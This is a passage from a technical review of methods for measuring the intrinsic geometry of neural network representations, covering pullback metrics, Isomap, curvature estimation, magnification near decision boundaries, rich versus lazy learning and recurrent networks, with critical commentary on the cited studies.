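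Photographs and text come without coordinates, so Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino build two-dimensional slices. For a model that generates images from text, they place the numerical encodings of four prompts at the corners of a square and blend them inside it. For an image classifier, they encode three photographs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, then blend the three codes and decode the blends into images. These images form a curved surface in the space of pixels, and the two blending weights are its coordinates.

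A slice can make two layers look more alike than they are. The largest relative stretch within the slice cannot exceed the largest over all directions, and the smallest cannot fall below the smallest over all directions, so at any input the similarity on the slice is at least as high as on the whole manifold. Low similarity on a slice is therefore good evidence that the layers differ at those inputs, but layers with high similarity there may still differ in directions outside the slice. The blends may also be unlike any natural image or prompt.

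### Shortest paths through neighbours

A researcher who has only the activations can measure distances along the manifold by finding the shortest route through links between neighbouring points, as Beshkov and colleagues did with mouse recordings. Tenenbaum et al. (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, introduced the best-known version, Isomap. It links each point either to all points within a chosen radius or to a fixed number of nearest points. After finding the shortest routes, it lays the points out in a low-dimensional space so that straight-line distances match the route lengths as closely as possible.

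The routes alone are enough to compare networks, since their lengths give a table of distances for each layer. Unlike MSA, this table reflects magnification and works for curves.

Each link replaces an arc with a shorter chord. On a circle of radius 1, a chord that spans an angle of t radians is shorter than its arc by a fraction of about t²/24, or about 1% for half a radian. Shorter links reduce this error but require more points. Tenenbaum et al. prove that with enough points, the estimates are within any chosen percentage of the true distances if the links are short compared with the bends in the shape and shorter than the gap between its separate folds.

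For a surface of area 10 whose sharpest bend has a radius of 1, the formula behind this guarantee requires about 300,000 evenly spread points to be accurate to within 10% with 95% probability. In practice, far fewer are often enough. For example, Tenenbaum et al. correctly flattened a Swiss roll using 1,000 points with seven neighbours each.

A link across a gap distorts estimated distances along the manifold much more than a link that cuts a corner. If a curve of activations forms an almost complete ring, one false link between its ends shortens the route between every pair of points more than half the curve's length apart, which is a quarter of all pairs.

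In *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability* (2002), Balasubramanian and Schwartz showed how easily such errors occur. To the 1,000 points of the Swiss roll, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the smallest dimension of the box around the data. With a link radius of 5, which had worked without noise, the flattened sheet was badly folded. They argued that choosing a suitable radius required knowing in advance the shape that the method is meant to discover.

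Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford replied in the same exchange that a slightly smaller radius, between 4.3 and 4.6, solved the problem. They suggested trying a range of radii and looking for one that links nearly all the points and gives distances that fit a flat layout well. On the noisy roll, a radius of 5 left 25% of the variance in the distances unexplained, while radii between 3.5 and 4.6 left at most 1%. With 1,000 points, the procedure worked as long as the noise was below about 12% of the gap between turns, and with 2,000 points the limit rose to 20%.

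The reply answers the objection for the Swiss roll, which is a rolled-up flat sheet. A doughnut or a sphere does not fit a flat layout of the same dimension even if every link is correct, so a poor fit there does not necessarily mean a false link. No choice of radius helps if the noise is as large as the gaps. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford left that case to future research.

### Paths along a fitted surface

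Fitting a smooth surface through the activations avoids the need for links. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) averages the activations for each concept in a set and fits a surface with its own coordinates to the averages. To measure the distance between two concepts, the researchers draw a straight line between them in the surface's coordinates and divide it into 150 equal parts. They then map the dividing points onto the surface and add up the straight-line distances in activation space between consecutive points.

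The method does the same for the network's output probabilities, then computes the correlation between the two tables of distances. This is called an isometry test, but a correlation of 1 is weaker than isometry, because the distances in one table can still be a multiple of those in the other plus a constant.

A straight line in the coordinates is also not always the shortest path, as with the outer equator of the doughnut. An open curve does not have this problem, because there is only one route between two points.

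### Distances measured through a decoder

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, use path lengths to match the representations of different networks. They start from an earlier idea of Moschella and colleagues. Instead of describing an input by its activations, which differ from network to network, one can describe it by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Moschella and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between activations. Yu and colleagues replace it with a length:

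1. Draw a straight line in activation space from the input's activations to those of the anchor.
2. Pass evenly spaced points on the line through the decoder, which is the part of the network after the layer.
3. Add up the distances between successive outputs.

MSA pulls the dot product in the hidden layer back to the inputs, whereas the relative geodesic method measures lengths with the metric that the outputs induce on the hidden layer.

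The straight line gives an upper limit on the geodesic distance, since the shortest path may bend. Yu and colleagues compared the two for 100 images from each of two datasets, using a simple autoencoder. The rank correlation between the straight-line and optimised results was at least 0.99, even with eight steps. They warn that the approximation may worsen in strongly curved regions, which typically lie far from the training data.

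The method worked well on pairs of autoencoders that had the same architecture but different starting weights. The researchers used each test image's description in the first network to find the same image in the second. With few anchors, they matched almost all of the 10,000 images correctly. With five anchors, they matched enough images to fit a linear map between the two networks, which let one network's decoder reconstruct images from the other's codes.

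A harder test used large pretrained vision models with different architectures and training methods. These models have no decoder that reconstructs images, so the researchers trained one of two other kinds of decoder on top of each model. One kind predicts an image's class, and they measured lengths between its class scores. The other, called Diet, learns to recognise each individual training image, and they measured lengths between its internal features.

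They tested every pair of models on retrieval and stitching. The retrieval score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so it is 1 if the correct image always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For stitching, they trained a classifier on one model's descriptions and measured its accuracy on another's, without further training.

| Dataset | Retrieval: cosine | Retrieval: class scores | Retrieval: Diet | Stitching: cosine | Stitching: class scores | Stitching: Diet |
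|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.387 | 90.7% | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.166 | 0.112 | 0.445 | 77.5% | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.221 | 0.412 | 0.566 | 54.9% | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.135 | 0.280 | 0.523 | 53.1% | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.068 | 0.025 | 0.314 | 38.4% | 59.0% | 41.6% |

Diet gave the best retrieval on every dataset. Class scores gave the best stitching on every dataset except ImageNet-1k, where the cosine did better than both Diet and class scores. Class scores were worse than the cosine at retrieval on three datasets, which makes sense because they discard most of what distinguishes two images of the same class.

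It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from measuring along a path, because both new versions add a trained decoder that the cosine version lacks, and the decoder may itself make the models more alike. If the decoder that predicts classes is linear, it maps a straight line in activation space to a straight line in the space of class scores. The length of that line is the straight-line distance between two sets of scores, so the measure doesn't use intrinsic geometry.

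The results show that path lengths can help translate between networks, but they are weak evidence that the networks compute in similar ways, because the decoders for different models learned the same task.

### Finding the inputs on which networks differ

Another approach searches for the small input changes to which two networks respond most differently. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) introduced a version for a single model of vision. It uses the Fisher information matrix to find the changes to an image that the model predicts people will notice most and least. These changes are the eigenvectors of the matrix with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Researchers can then test the prediction by showing people the altered images.

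To compare two models, Zhou and colleagues later solved Gv = λG′v, the equation in step 4 of MSA, and used the directions with the largest and smallest λ. Feather and colleagues extended this to any number of models. For each model, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its sensitivities to two distortions. They then search for the pair of distortions that makes this log ratio vary most across the models, and call that pair the principal distortions. Comparing four models this way takes one pair of distortions, instead of the six needed to compare them two at a time.

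With two models, the difference between their log ratios is m = ½ log(λmax/λmin), and the spectral ratio distance is 1 − e^(−m). The two methods therefore use the same quantity at each input, but MSA averages it into a score, while the principal distortion method produces images that people can look at.

Feather and colleagues applied the method to several layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, for 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in textured, high-contrast parts of the image, and ResNet50 to distortions in smooth parts such as plain backgrounds. This difference appeared in three training runs of each architecture. Adding one of the distortions to an image often changed one network's predicted class but not the other's, so the difference in the hidden layers affected the output.

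They then added networks trained on images with altered textures, which was intended to make the networks rely on shape. The principal distortions still separated the networks by architecture. When they instead added networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to cause errors), the distortions separated the networks by how they were trained. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the resistant networks were more sensitive to smooth changes in colour and shading.

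All this holds only for very small changes around each image, and it assumes equal, independent noise in all units. Rank is also a problem. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but the last ResNet50 layer in the comparison has 2,048 units, so some distortions must have no effect on that layer to first order, and the log ratio has no upper limit. Feather and colleagues suggest adding a small multiple of the identity matrix if this causes problems, though their own searches ran without it. The distortions they found separate the networks strongly, but stronger ones may exist.

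### Estimating curvature from recordings

Neuroscientists have also tried to measure how a shape bends. In *Quantifying Extrinsic Curvature in Neural Manifolds*, Acosta, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) fitted an autoencoder whose internal code has the topology they expected, such as a circle, a sphere or a torus. The decoder gives a formula for the shape, and the formula's derivatives give the extrinsic curvature at every point. They recovered the curvature of artificial shapes with realistic noise, and tested the method on recordings of place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location. A ring has only extrinsic curvature, because curves have no intrinsic curvature.

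*Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) extends this work to intrinsic curvature. The researchers fitted a normalizing flow, an invertible network, to neural activity and analysed ten of its internal variables. For each pair of variables, they computed the sectional curvature, the Gaussian curvature of the two-dimensional surface that the pair spans. They also computed the scalar curvature at each point.

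Curvature is harder to estimate than the metric because it depends on second derivatives. The gentle ripple in the previous section moved no point by more than 0.009, but it changed slopes by up to 0.9 and second derivatives by up to 90. An error of that shape in a fitted surface would be invisible in a plot of the activations but would overwhelm any real curvature. The fitting method has to rule out such ripples by smoothing the surface, so the estimated curvature depends partly on the amount of smoothing.

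## Feedforward networks: what training does to the metric

A classifier turns gradual changes in its input into abrupt changes in its output. Researchers have used the pullback metric to find where in a feedforward network this happens, and for which inputs.

### Three units and a circle

Pellegrino and Chadwick trained a small network to decide which half of a circle an angle θ lies in. The network passes the point (cos θ, sin θ) through three tanh units and combines their activations into one output. The correct output is 1 for angles between 0 and 180 degrees and −1 for the others, so the class boundaries are at 0 and 180 degrees.

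With one input coordinate, G is a single number, the squared rate at which the activations move as θ changes. Each unit's rate is the product of the slope of tanh at that angle and the rate at which the unit's weighted input changes. Suppose a unit computes tanh(2 sin θ). At a boundary, tanh is steepest and sin θ changes fastest, so the activation changes at a rate of 2 per radian. At 45 degrees the rate is 0.30, and at 90 degrees, in the middle of a class, it is zero. The third of all angles that lie within 30 degrees of a boundary take up 79% of the length of this representation.

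The trained network had the same kind of stretching at both boundaries, while an untrained one did not. When Pellegrino and Chadwick repeated the experiment with other activation functions, the metrics differed before training but had a consistent pattern afterwards. They take this as a hint that the networks solve the task in the same way.

The output of any network that solves this task must change quickly at the boundaries, but the hidden layer need not stretch the angles there. The output depends on a weighted sum of the hidden activations, which changes at a rate of at most ‖d‖√G, where d is the vector of weights. A hidden layer that spaces all angles evenly could therefore still produce an abrupt output if the readout weights were large. The stretching in the trained network shows that training made the hidden layer contribute to the rapid change in output.

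### Magnification near decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues had tested a similar idea in 2023 for inputs with two or more dimensions, using the volume element. Their hypothesis came from work on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. In 1999, Amari and Wu proposed changing such a classifier's measure of similarity to magnify the area near its decision boundary, which improved accuracy on some small tasks. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues asked whether neural networks learn to do this without being explicitly trained to.

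Before training, nothing in a network can reflect the task. In an infinitely wide layer with random weights, the volume element depends only on an input's distance from the origin. The effect of training is hard to calculate, but Zavatone-Veth and colleagues solved one simple case, a wide layer of n units that square their weighted inputs. If the network must learn a single example x with target y, the volume element at another input changes on average by a factor of about

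- 1 + (1/n)(y²/‖x‖⁴ − 1)(4ρ⁴/3 + (d + 2)ρ² + 1),

where d is the number of input coordinates and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. For the example (1, 1) with target 0, the layer shrinks areas by about 6.3/n along the line through the example and by 1/n at right angles to it. So even one example changes the geometry everywhere, but most strongly in its own direction.

In experiments on more realistic cases, they trained networks with 5, 20 or 250 hidden units to separate points on either side of a wavy line. The volume element initially had no clear relation to the line, but it developed peaks near the line during training. The magnified region followed the line closely with 250 units, but only roughly with 5. In a network with three hidden layers, every hidden layer magnified the region around the boundary, and the contrast with other regions grew from layer to layer.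 They also computed the curvature in some of these small networks, and found some structure related to the task, but the pattern was harder to interpret.

Images have too many dimensions to map in this way, so the researchers blended pairs or triples of images and computed the volume element for the blends. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the volume element was small near the original images and large about halfway between a 7 and a 6, where the predicted digit changed. Among blends of three digits, it was largest near the centre, where several boundaries meet. Halfway blends of two digits look unnatural, and that alone could have caused the effect. As a partial check, the researchers tested ambiguous digits produced by a generative model and found that these also had larger volume elements on average than clear digits.

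They found the same pattern in ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, after training it on small colour photographs. Two of their controls help to explain it:

- When the network misclassified an image, it magnified the area near the resulting incorrect boundary too.
- Among blends of three correctly classified images of the same class, there was no such magnification.

The magnification therefore depends on the network's decisions, correct or not, and blending images alone does not produce it.

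Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also trained the same architecture with Barlow Twins, which uses no labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to its features. The features magnified the area near the classifier's boundaries, so training with labels is not always necessary for this effect. SimCLR, which also uses no labels, produced no clear pattern. The researchers suggest that this is because SimCLR rescales all feature vectors to the same length, which may make ordinary distances between unscaled features inappropriate.

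They leave open whether magnification helps a network classify new inputs. It could also make the network too sensitive to small input changes, such as those that create adversarial examples. Later studies of decision boundaries address this question only indirectly. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that boundaries pass close to natural inputs within large subspaces, and that training on adversarial examples makes the boundaries straighter. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) estimates the size of a boundary from the volume of a thin region around it. Both papers measure boundaries in input space, and these boundaries depend only on the network's predictions, not on how its hidden layers produce them.

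### XOR on a torus

Brandon and colleagues studied a task in which a network receives the cosines and sines of two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, sorts each angle into the upper or lower half of the circle, and then applies a logical rule. For XOR, the output should be 1 if exactly one angle is in the upper half. For AND, it should be 1 only if both are.

They first worked out how a linear network learns AND. From small initial weights, such a network learns a single feature, sin θ₁ + sin θ₂. The strength u of this feature, measured from input to output, follows an S-shaped curve over training time t:

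- u(t) = S e^(St/τ) / (e^(St/τ) − 1 + S/u₀),

where u₀ is its initial strength, τ is set by the learning rate, and S = √2/π, or about 0.45, is its final strength. The hidden layer's metric is then approximately

- G = ½a²T + R.

The matrix T has cos²θ₁ and cos²θ₂ on its diagonal and cos θ₁ cos θ₂ in its off-diagonal entries. The number a is the strength of the feature in the hidden layer, and R comes from the part of the random initial weights that training leaves unchanged. As a grows, T has a greater effect on the metric.

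T stretches each angle most at its class boundaries, where the cosine is 1 or −1, and not at all in the middle of a class. Its determinant is zero because both angles move the activations along the same line. A linear layer cannot make the transition sharper than a cosine, so it cannot turn an angle into a yes-or-no answer.

When Brandon and colleagues trained a network with four tanh hidden units on XOR, the weights from the cosines of the two input angles fell close to zero. The hidden layer responded almost only to the sines, whose signs show which half of the circle each angle is in. Its metric was large near the boundaries between halves and small elsewhere, so the layer nearly reduced each angle to one of two values.

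For XOR, crossing either boundary always changes the correct answer, so the locations of the stretching cannot distinguish sorting the angles from applying the rule. AND and OR are more informative because crossing a boundary does not always change the answer. In these tasks, the hidden layer stretches the inputs along all the boundaries, but the output changes quickly along only some of them. This is evidence that the first layer sorts the angles and the later computation applies the rule.

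How a network divides the task between layers depends on its depth. Computing XOR from two yes-or-no inputs requires a hidden layer, so a network with only one hidden layer has no separate layer for sorting the angles first. Brandon and colleagues found that networks with one and two hidden layers learned XOR about equally well but had different metrics. In the deeper network, the first hidden layer had the same simple pattern as in the AND and OR networks. In the shallower one, the sensitivity to each angle rose and fell repeatedly across the boundaries, which suggests that its single hidden layer combined both steps.

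Here the metric differed between two networks with similar outputs, and their architectures are an independent reason to expect that they compute differently. Brandon and colleagues did not compare the networks with Procrustes or RSA, so the experiment does not show that extrinsic measures would have missed the difference.

When XOR networks were trained with more random noise in the angles, the hidden layer stretched the inputs less near the boundaries, and the output changed more gradually. The output closely matched the probability that the true angle was in the upper half, given the noisy one. For small noise with standard deviation σ, this probability rises at a rate of about 0.4/σ at a boundary, which is 4 per radian if σ is 0.1 and 2 per radian if σ is 0.2. So the amount of stretching partly reflects how confident the network can be near the boundary.

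### Rich and lazy learning

Two networks with the same architecture can learn the same task differently. In rich learning, training builds task-specific features in the hidden layers. In lazy learning, the hidden features stay close to their random initial state, and training mostly finds a readout that works with them. Small initial weights tend to produce rich learning, and large ones tend to produce lazy learning.

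The formula for the linear network suggests why. If the initial weights are small and balanced between the two layers, ½a² ends at about 0.23. R is much smaller than this when the initial weights are small, so the task determines the final metric. If they are large, R can be much larger than 0.23, and the metric stays mostly random.

Brandon and colleagues compared the two regimes on XOR using networks with 100 hidden units, leaving out a square region of the torus during training. (The interval printed for this region covers the whole torus, which must be a mistake.) Only the rich networks gave correct answers for the held-out inputs, and they also generalised better on AND.

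This is because the rich networks had learned to ignore the cosines. The angles 10 and 170 degrees have the same sine, so a layer that uses only sines gives them the same activations. A network that learns the right answer for 170 degrees therefore also gets 10 degrees right, even if 10 degrees was missing from training. The lazy networks kept nearly independent random projections of all four inputs, so they could not generalize this way.

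This advantage depends on more than the metric. A unit that computes sin θ has G = cos²θ and folds the circle of angles onto a line segment, giving 10 and 170 degrees the same output. Another layer could have the same metric but place the angles around a closed loop of length 4, crowded together near 90 and 270 degrees. If that loop were circular, 10 and 170 degrees would be 1.65 apart along it and about 1.2 apart in a straight line, so the answer for one would not automatically carry over to the other. Distinguishing the folded circle from such a loop requires comparing the positions of distant inputs.

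The regimes also differed in curvature. The rich XOR networks had sharp peaks of positive Gaussian curvature near the class centres, where each angle is 90 or 270 degrees. The lazy networks were mostly flat, with small peaks in random places. On AND, the rich network's curvature was negative in one quadrant of the torus and positive in the other three, matching the arrangement of the correct answers.

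Brandon and colleagues explain the XOR peaks with a formula that has cos⁴θ₁ cos⁴θ₂ in its denominator, and conclude that the curvature becomes infinite where either cosine is zero. But the numerator can also be zero there. For example, if a layer's activations were just the two sines, the surface would be a flat square folded onto itself, with zero curvature everywhere except on the folds, where it is undefined.

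A better explanation is that the folds cross at the class centres, where four copies of the same corner of the surface meet. If the two sines move the activations in directions 60 degrees apart, rather than 90, the four corners add up to 240 degrees instead of 360, forming a tip like that of a paper cone. The weights from the cosines are small but nonzero, so the tip is slightly rounded and its curvature is large but finite. This fits Brandon and colleagues' observation that a small change in either angle moves the activations in the same direction at these peaks.

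The rich networks were also more robust to some kinds of noise. Noise in the angles affected both regimes about equally. When the researchers embedded the torus in a higher-dimensional space and added noise in all directions, the rich networks kept more of their accuracy, and their advantage grew with the number of dimensions. Most of this noise points away from the torus, in directions that the rich networks had learned to ignore. A metric computed only from the two angles cannot show this robustness, because it contains no information about inputs off the torus.

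### Comparing the regimes with MSA and Procrustes

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino directly compared intrinsic and extrinsic measures. Their inputs are points in a flat square embedded in 100 dimensions, and the classes are equal sectors of a disc. The networks have one hidden layer of 500 tanh units, with initial weights at a scale of 0.1 for rich learning and 10 for lazy learning.

The hidden activations of the two trained networks looked much alike when plotted along the directions of greatest variation. Their Procrustes similarity was nearly perfect, but their MSA similarity was low, even compared with the differences between training runs in the same regime. These scores cover the whole square, but the networks were trained only on the disc inside it, so about 21% of the area lies outside the training range.

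In a map of the spectral ratio over the disc, the rich and lazy networks differed most near the class boundaries, and their metrics were closer to each other near the class centres. The unseen corners are therefore not the whole explanation.

The researchers then computed two properties of each network's metric, the volume element and the Dirichlet density, which is the sum of the squared stretches in two perpendicular directions. In the rich networks, both were higher along the class boundaries than elsewhere, and the difference was clearer for the Dirichlet density. That would be expected if the layer stretches inputs mainly across a boundary, because stretching a patch fivefold in one direction multiplies its area by 5 but its Dirichlet density by 13, from 1 + 1 to 25 + 1. MSA can detect this kind of stretching but not uniform magnification.

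The rich networks magnified the regions near class boundaries, which supports the earlier finding, but the lazy ones kept their mostly random initial geometry. Magnification in the hidden layer therefore results from feature learning, and not every classifier needs it.

With very small initial weights, tanh hardly bends its input, so all the rich networks started with a nearly flat, evenly spaced plane, which training then changed a lot. The lazy networks' metrics changed little during training, and most of the variation among these networks came from the random seed, which determines the initial weights.

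Lazy networks pose a difficulty for the view that intrinsic geometry identifies a computation. An untrained lazy network can't do the task, but its hidden layer has almost the same metric as that of the trained network with the same seed. The trained network works mainly because of its readout, which the hidden layer's metric does not include. Two lazy networks trained from different seeds learn the same task in the same regime, but their metrics differ because their random features differ. MSA correctly measures this difference in geometry, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the networks compute differently.

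### When other measures give the same ranking

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also varied the regime (rich or lazy), the task (two or five classes) and the seed, and compared networks that shared progressively fewer of these settings. MSA similarity fell in even steps as the number of differences grew. The other measures showed only small differences between rich and lazy networks, and some gave high similarity scores to networks with the fewest settings in common.

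An appendix to the same paper reports how well each measure's ranking agreed with that of MSA:

| Measure | Rank correlation with MSA |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 1 |
| RSA | 1 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 1 |
| Linear regression in both directions | 0.8 |
| CCA | 0.74 |

Procrustes, RSA and kernel CKA ranked the comparisons in the same order as MSA. They detected the differences between networks, but gave them smaller values than MSA did.

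The size of a score means little without a point of reference, because rescaling can change it without changing any ranking. For instance, taking the square root turns a Procrustes distance of 0.04 into 0.2, which looks five times as large. So the contrast between "near-perfect" Procrustes similarity and "low" MSA similarity is partly a difference in scale. A fairer test would divide each measure's difference between regimes by its difference between seeds. Rank correlations do not provide this ratio, so MSA may still separate the regimes more reliably when measurements are noisy or the sample of inputs is small.

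The perfect correlations may also rest on very few comparisons. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino do not state how many they ranked, but values of 0.8 and 0.74 can arise from as few as four, and two unrelated measures would rank four comparisons identically one time in 24. The result is therefore weak evidence that extrinsic measures generally rank networks as MSA does. It still shows that this experiment does not support the claim that extrinsic measures miss the difference between rich and lazy learning. The experiment does support the narrower warning that a Procrustes score close to 1 does not mean that two networks have learned in the same way.

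In the constructed examples from earlier sections, Procrustes and MSA rank the swirled plane and the Swiss roll in opposite orders, and no change of scale can make the rankings agree. Apart from CCA and linear regression, the measures in the rich and lazy test showed no such reversal.

### The layers of ResNet18

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also used MSA to compare layers within ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet-34 that classifies photographs. They used the surface of blended photographs from the previous section as input.

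The metric changed progressively from layer to layer. This is consistent with what Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found in ResNet-34, where the volume element near a boundary differed more from its value at the test images in later blocks. But the two results describe different aspects of the metric.

The architecture also gives reason to expect a gradual change. Each block of a ResNet adds its result to a copy of its input, so neighbouring layers share much of their content even before training. An untrained ResNet18 would be a useful control for measuring how much of the progression comes from this design rather than from learning to classify.

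## Recurrent networks: geometry that changes over time

A recurrent network uses the same units at every moment, so its representation changes over time instead of from layer to layer. Its input also arrives over time, so each point on the input manifold is a whole signal, such as an angle shown for half a second and then a pause. Pellegrino and Chadwick extended the pullback metric to this case.

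### Time as an extra coordinate

Suppose m numbers, κ₁ to κₘ, specify the input signal. The network's state then depends on those m numbers and the time t. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that the states therefore fill at most m + 1 dimensions, however many units the network has, and at most m at any single moment.

The limit depends on the number of ways the signal can vary, m, not on the number of input channels. A constant angle, supplied as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), takes two channels but has m = 1. Morse code takes one channel but has infinite m, because a message can have any length. Random noise also has infinite m, so Pellegrino and Chadwick analyse one fixed noise signal at a time.

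A standard recurrent network follows the equation

- dx/dt = f = Wφ(x) − x + Bu(t),

where x is the state of the units, u is the input, W and B are the recurrent and input weights, and φ is an activation function such as tanh. Let A be the matrix of rates at which the state changes with each κ. Differentiating the equation gives A its own equation:

- dA/dt = (WΦ − I)A + B ∂u/∂κ, starting from A = 0.

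Here Φ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of φ at the current state. A computer can solve this equation forwards in time, alongside the network itself. The Jacobian consists of f, for a small change in time, and A, for small changes in the input, so the metric is

| | Time | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Time | ‖f‖² | fᵀA |
| Input | Aᵀf | AᵀA |

The first entry is the squared speed of the state, which falls to zero if the network settles. AᵀA is the metric from earlier sections, taken at one moment. The off-diagonal entries compare the effect of changing the input with the effect of letting time pass. Pellegrino and Chadwick used these entries to study a model they had fitted to brain recordings from a person following instructions to draw lines. During the movement, lengthening the line moved the state in nearly the same direction as letting time pass, which suggests that the activity runs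 faster for longer lines.

The metric can change over time even in a network of two linear units. Each unit receives its own constant input with a weight of 1, but the first feeds back to itself with a weight of 0.9 and the second with a weight of −1. Solving the equation for A gives a stretch of 10(1 − e^(−0.1t)) for the first input and (1 − e^(−2t))/2 for the second. The stretches are similar at t = 0.2 (0.20 and 0.16) but far apart at t = 10 (6.3 and 0.5).

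In a linear network, the slopes in Φ never change, so a cue that is the same for all inputs cannot affect A. With tanh units, such a cue can change the slopes and therefore A. If it pushes the first unit to where the slope of tanh is 0.1, the feedback falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and the stretch settles near 1.1 instead of 10.

### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

The limit of m + 1 applies to the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape. The embedding dimension is the number of straight directions needed to contain the shape. A spiral staircase's handrail has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 3. Recurrent weights of rank r limit the embedding dimension instead. Pellegrino and Chadwick note that with d input channels, the state mostly stays within r + d directions.

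Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, measured the intrinsic and embedding dimensions in networks with 256 recurrent units. They trained ten networks on each of 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. They estimated the intrinsic dimension from small neighbourhoods of states, discarding those that were too curved. They estimated the embedding dimension by counting the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that carried more variance than expected by chance.

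In one task, the network receives a direction as input and has to respond immediately in the same direction. Its states form a cone, with the silent state at the tip and the states that encode the response in a ring at the wide end. Time runs along the cone and the response direction runs around it, so the intrinsic dimension should be 2. The estimate was 2.35, but there were 7 principal components because the cone tilts into several more dimensions of the state space.

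| Task | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to one direction | 2.2 to 2.6 | 3 to 11 |
| Choose the stronger of two directions, shown together | mostly 2 to 3 | 4 to 15 |
| Choose the stronger of two directions, shown in turn | mostly 3.5 to 4 | 4 to 15 |

The embedding dimension often varied between networks trained on the same task, but the intrinsic dimension usually varied much less. However, some networks that received both directions together had an intrinsic dimension of 4 or 5, and a few that received them one after the other had one near 2. For tasks that require matching two stimuli, the paper gives inconsistent values, mostly 2 to 2.5 in the text but 3 to 4 in a figure caption.

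The steadiness of the intrinsic dimension also depends on the estimator. A common method that uses only each state's two nearest neighbours gave values from 5 to 12 on the tasks with one direction. Fadanni and colleagues attribute this to noise, which dominates the smallest distances. After they thinned out the data, the same method gave about 2.5.

For the choice tasks, the theorem alone would allow five dimensions (two directions, two strengths and time), more than the networks used. The estimates of 2 to 3 suggest that, when both directions appear together, the networks retain little more than the response and the time. When the directions appear in turn, the network has to store the first one, which may explain the extra dimension.

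### Discarding an irrelevant input

Dimension is a whole number in theory, but compression is gradual. Pellegrino and Chadwick used the metric to track compression in a network of 100 units that receives two noisy inputs. The average strength of each input lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A cue indicates which input is relevant, and the network must output the sign of that input at t = 10. With the cue fixed, the inputs have two dimensions, so the states occupy at most three.

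At t = 0.2, the three diagonal entries of the metric were roughly equal. By t = 10, the entry for time was close to zero because the network had settled, and the entry for the irrelevant input was much smaller than the one for the relevant input. Changing the cue changed which input the network compressed. Along the relevant input, the stretching was strongest near the decision boundary, where that input is zero, as in the classifiers of the previous section.

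Earlier explanations of this task approximated the network's dynamics as linear near the states where it settles. In these explanations, the cue determines which input aligns with a dominant direction of the recurrent dynamics. Pellegrino and Chadwick found the same mechanism without linearising. At first, both inputs moved the state partly along the leading direction of the recurrent weights. Over time, the relevant input became more aligned with that direction and the irrelevant input became less aligned.

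To test whether the compression matters for the task, they trained networks with a penalty on the ratio of the two inputs' entries in the metric. In one version, the penalty kept the ratio near 1, so the network could not favour either input. In another, they first trained only the recurrent weights to bring the ratio to 50, then froze them and trained the other weights on the task.

| Network | Mean squared error |
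|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.968 |
| Trained normally | 0.001 |
| Trained with the ratio held near 1 | 0.239 |
| Recurrent weights left random | 0.234 |
| Recurrent weights trained only for a ratio of 50 | 0.001 |

Pellegrino and Chadwick conclude that warping is necessary and sufficient for the task, but both claims need qualification. The target of 50 applied to whichever input was relevant under the current cue, so the recurrent weights had already learned which input to keep and lacked only the step from the input to its sign. Pellegrino and Chadwick also don't report how many networks they averaged over, and the standard deviation in the third row (0.257) is larger than the average.

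A small counterexample, which is not in their paper, shows that compression in x is not strictly necessary. Take three units with no recurrent weights. The first receives 50u₁, the second receives 50u₂, and the third receives a constant 20. When u₁ is relevant, the cue adds 20 to the second unit, and when u₂ is relevant, it adds 20 to the first. The output is

- tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) − tanh(x₃).

The unit that receives the extra 20 stays where tanh is almost exactly 1, so it cancels the third unit and leaves tanh of 50 times the relevant input, which has the right sign. But x stretches both inputs equally at all times. The compression happens in the tanh of the readout, after the point where Pellegrino and Chadwick measure the metric. They would have found it if they had measured tanh(x) instead.

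Without recurrent weights, the three units would filter out noise poorly, because they average the input over only about the last unit of time. The penalty experiment is still evidence that ordinary training on noisy inputs relies on compression within the recurrent state.

### Storing two angles and recalling them in turn

The second task in the same study requires memory. The network receives two angles one after the other and, after a variable delay, a cue to output them in the same order. While the network holds only the first angle, its possible states at any moment form a loop. Once it has received both angles, these states form a torus.

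Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that this torus cannot cross itself if the network always answers correctly. Suppose two different pairs of angles led to the same state during the delay. The network would receive the same input from then on and produce the same outputs, so its answer would be wrong for at least one pair. With three stored angles, the same argument gives a three-dimensional torus.

The readout has fixed weights but must produce the first angle and then the second. The flat four-unit torus from earlier sections can illustrate two simple ways to do this. Its activations are (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b), where a and b are the stored angles.

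- Realignment: The readout uses only the first two units. After the first recall, the network exchanges the two pairs of units, which brings b into the position that a occupied.
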